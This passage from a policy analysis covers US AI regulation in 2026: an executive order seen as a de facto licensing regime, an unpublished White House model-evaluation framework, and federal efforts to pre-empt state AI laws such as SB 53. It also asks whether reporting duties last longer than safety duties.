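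The order does not create a licensing system in law. Just Security explains that the administration would have to invoke an existing statute, which the order does not do, or get Congress to pass a new one. But the Center for American Progress and *What Should Be Done* (2026), by a commentator at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, both conclude that the United States now has a licensing system in practice. A developer that has watched a competitor lose its main product for over two weeks will think carefully before refusing a request, regardless of section 3(c).

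The revoked duty looks mild compared with this. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that Trump's team seemed set to produce "something far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's had. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) cites a Politico report that some in the industry were longing for Biden-style regulation. When a frontier model alarmed officials in 2026, they had no reporting duty to build on, and they turned to a much harsher power.

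#### The unpublished framework

White House officials showed the framework to companies at a meeting on 4 August but did not let anyone copy or photograph it, so the companies that took part are working largely from memory. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia attended. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

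The order calls for classifying only the process of benchmarking models' cyber abilities. It does not tell officials to hide the list of trusted partners or the general definition of a covered model, but Fortune (2026) reports that much of the industry knew neither. Companies that were not at the meeting may decline to take part because they don't know what they would be joining.

Protect Democracy, the legal group that published *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), sued for the document under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September. The White House had not released it by 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, or by mid-October, when Conner reviewed the open questions. The framework's secrecy also makes it useless as evidence on durability, because outsiders cannot tell whether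 officials have changed it or stopped using it.

### Attempts to override state laws

The state laws have survived several attempts in Washington to override them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed that December, according to Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025). House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure but that Republicans were still looking for others, as Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reports.

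Neither attempt exempted reporting duties for being light, and defenders of those duties did not rely on that argument. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025), lawmakers defended states' ability to enforce their own AI laws in general. SB 53 benefited from a broad dislike of federal interference that would have protected a stricter law equally well.

Trump then acted alone, ordering the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones by 11 March 2026. Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* expected that deadline to show how far the policy would reach. The list was to include laws that might violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech by compelling companies to disclose or report information. Trump also told the Federal Communications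 Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules.

Reporting duties were therefore a named target, on a ground that does not apply to most safety duties. A company can argue that a law requiring it to publish its views on catastrophic risk compels it to speak, but it would struggle to argue this about a law requiring it to secure its model weights. The argument is also weaker against a confidential notice of training compute than against SB 53's published frameworks, because the notice is a number sent to an official. But by asking for a federal standard, Trump implied that he objected more to fifty different sets of reports than to reporting itself.

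The bipartisan Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, takes a similar approach. For three years, states could not regulate how companies develop advanced models, and in return the largest developers would face compulsory federal audits. Your AI Reference (2026), citing Roll Call, reports that the draft would override AB 2013, a California law that only requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Bullock calls the draft the best federal frontier safety framework yet proposed, but thinks its sweeping pre-emption of state law would make it do more harm than good as written.

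Congress does not appear to have passed the June draft or any other pre-emption law. If it passed the draft, several state disclosure laws would lapse, but reporting would continue under new federal disclosure and audit duties.

### Other explanations for the pattern

Legal form predicts what happened better than content does. Leaving aside Executive Order 14409, whose author is still in office, six measures were issued or enacted: Executive Order 14110, the Diffusion Rule, SB 53, the RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the EU AI Act. The executive branch made the first two alone, and both are gone. Legislatures passed the other four, and all remain law, though New York and the EU have amended theirs. If two of the six had failed at random, the chance that they would be exactly the two executive measures is

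1 ÷ 15 ≈ 7%

because there are 15 ways to choose two items from six. With so few cases, even a perfect pattern is only moderately convincing.

The same two measures also came under a new president who had promised to undo his predecessor's work. None of the four statutes has yet come under a government elected on a promise to repeal it. It is therefore impossible to separate the effect of being an executive order from the effect of a hostile successor. But a hostile successor is a greater threat to an order, which a president can revoke quickly and alone, than to a statute, which can be repealed only with a majority in the legislature. California will offer some evidence after Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

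Laws that combine reporting with safety duties also make the two hard to compare. Section 4.2 is the only compulsory measure in the table that was not tied to a safety duty, and it failed. Article 52 requires only a notice, but it shares its threshold with Article 55, so companies and politicians treat the two as a package. SB 53 and the RAISE Act combine reports with a duty to follow a published framework. When such a law survives, nobody can tell whether the reporting helped the safety duty survive, the safety duty gave people a reason to defend the reporting, or neither mattered.

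Legislators also consider a law's opponents when they decide what it will require. They tend to settle for reporting where resistance is strongest, as in New York, and ask for more where it is weaker. Reporting duties may therefore face stronger opposition from the start than safety duties do, and a simple comparison of how long each lasts would make reporting look less durable than it is. New York's change from a ban to a register avoids this problem because the opponents stayed the same, but it is evidence only of what the legislature was willing to enact, because the register has not yet taken effect.
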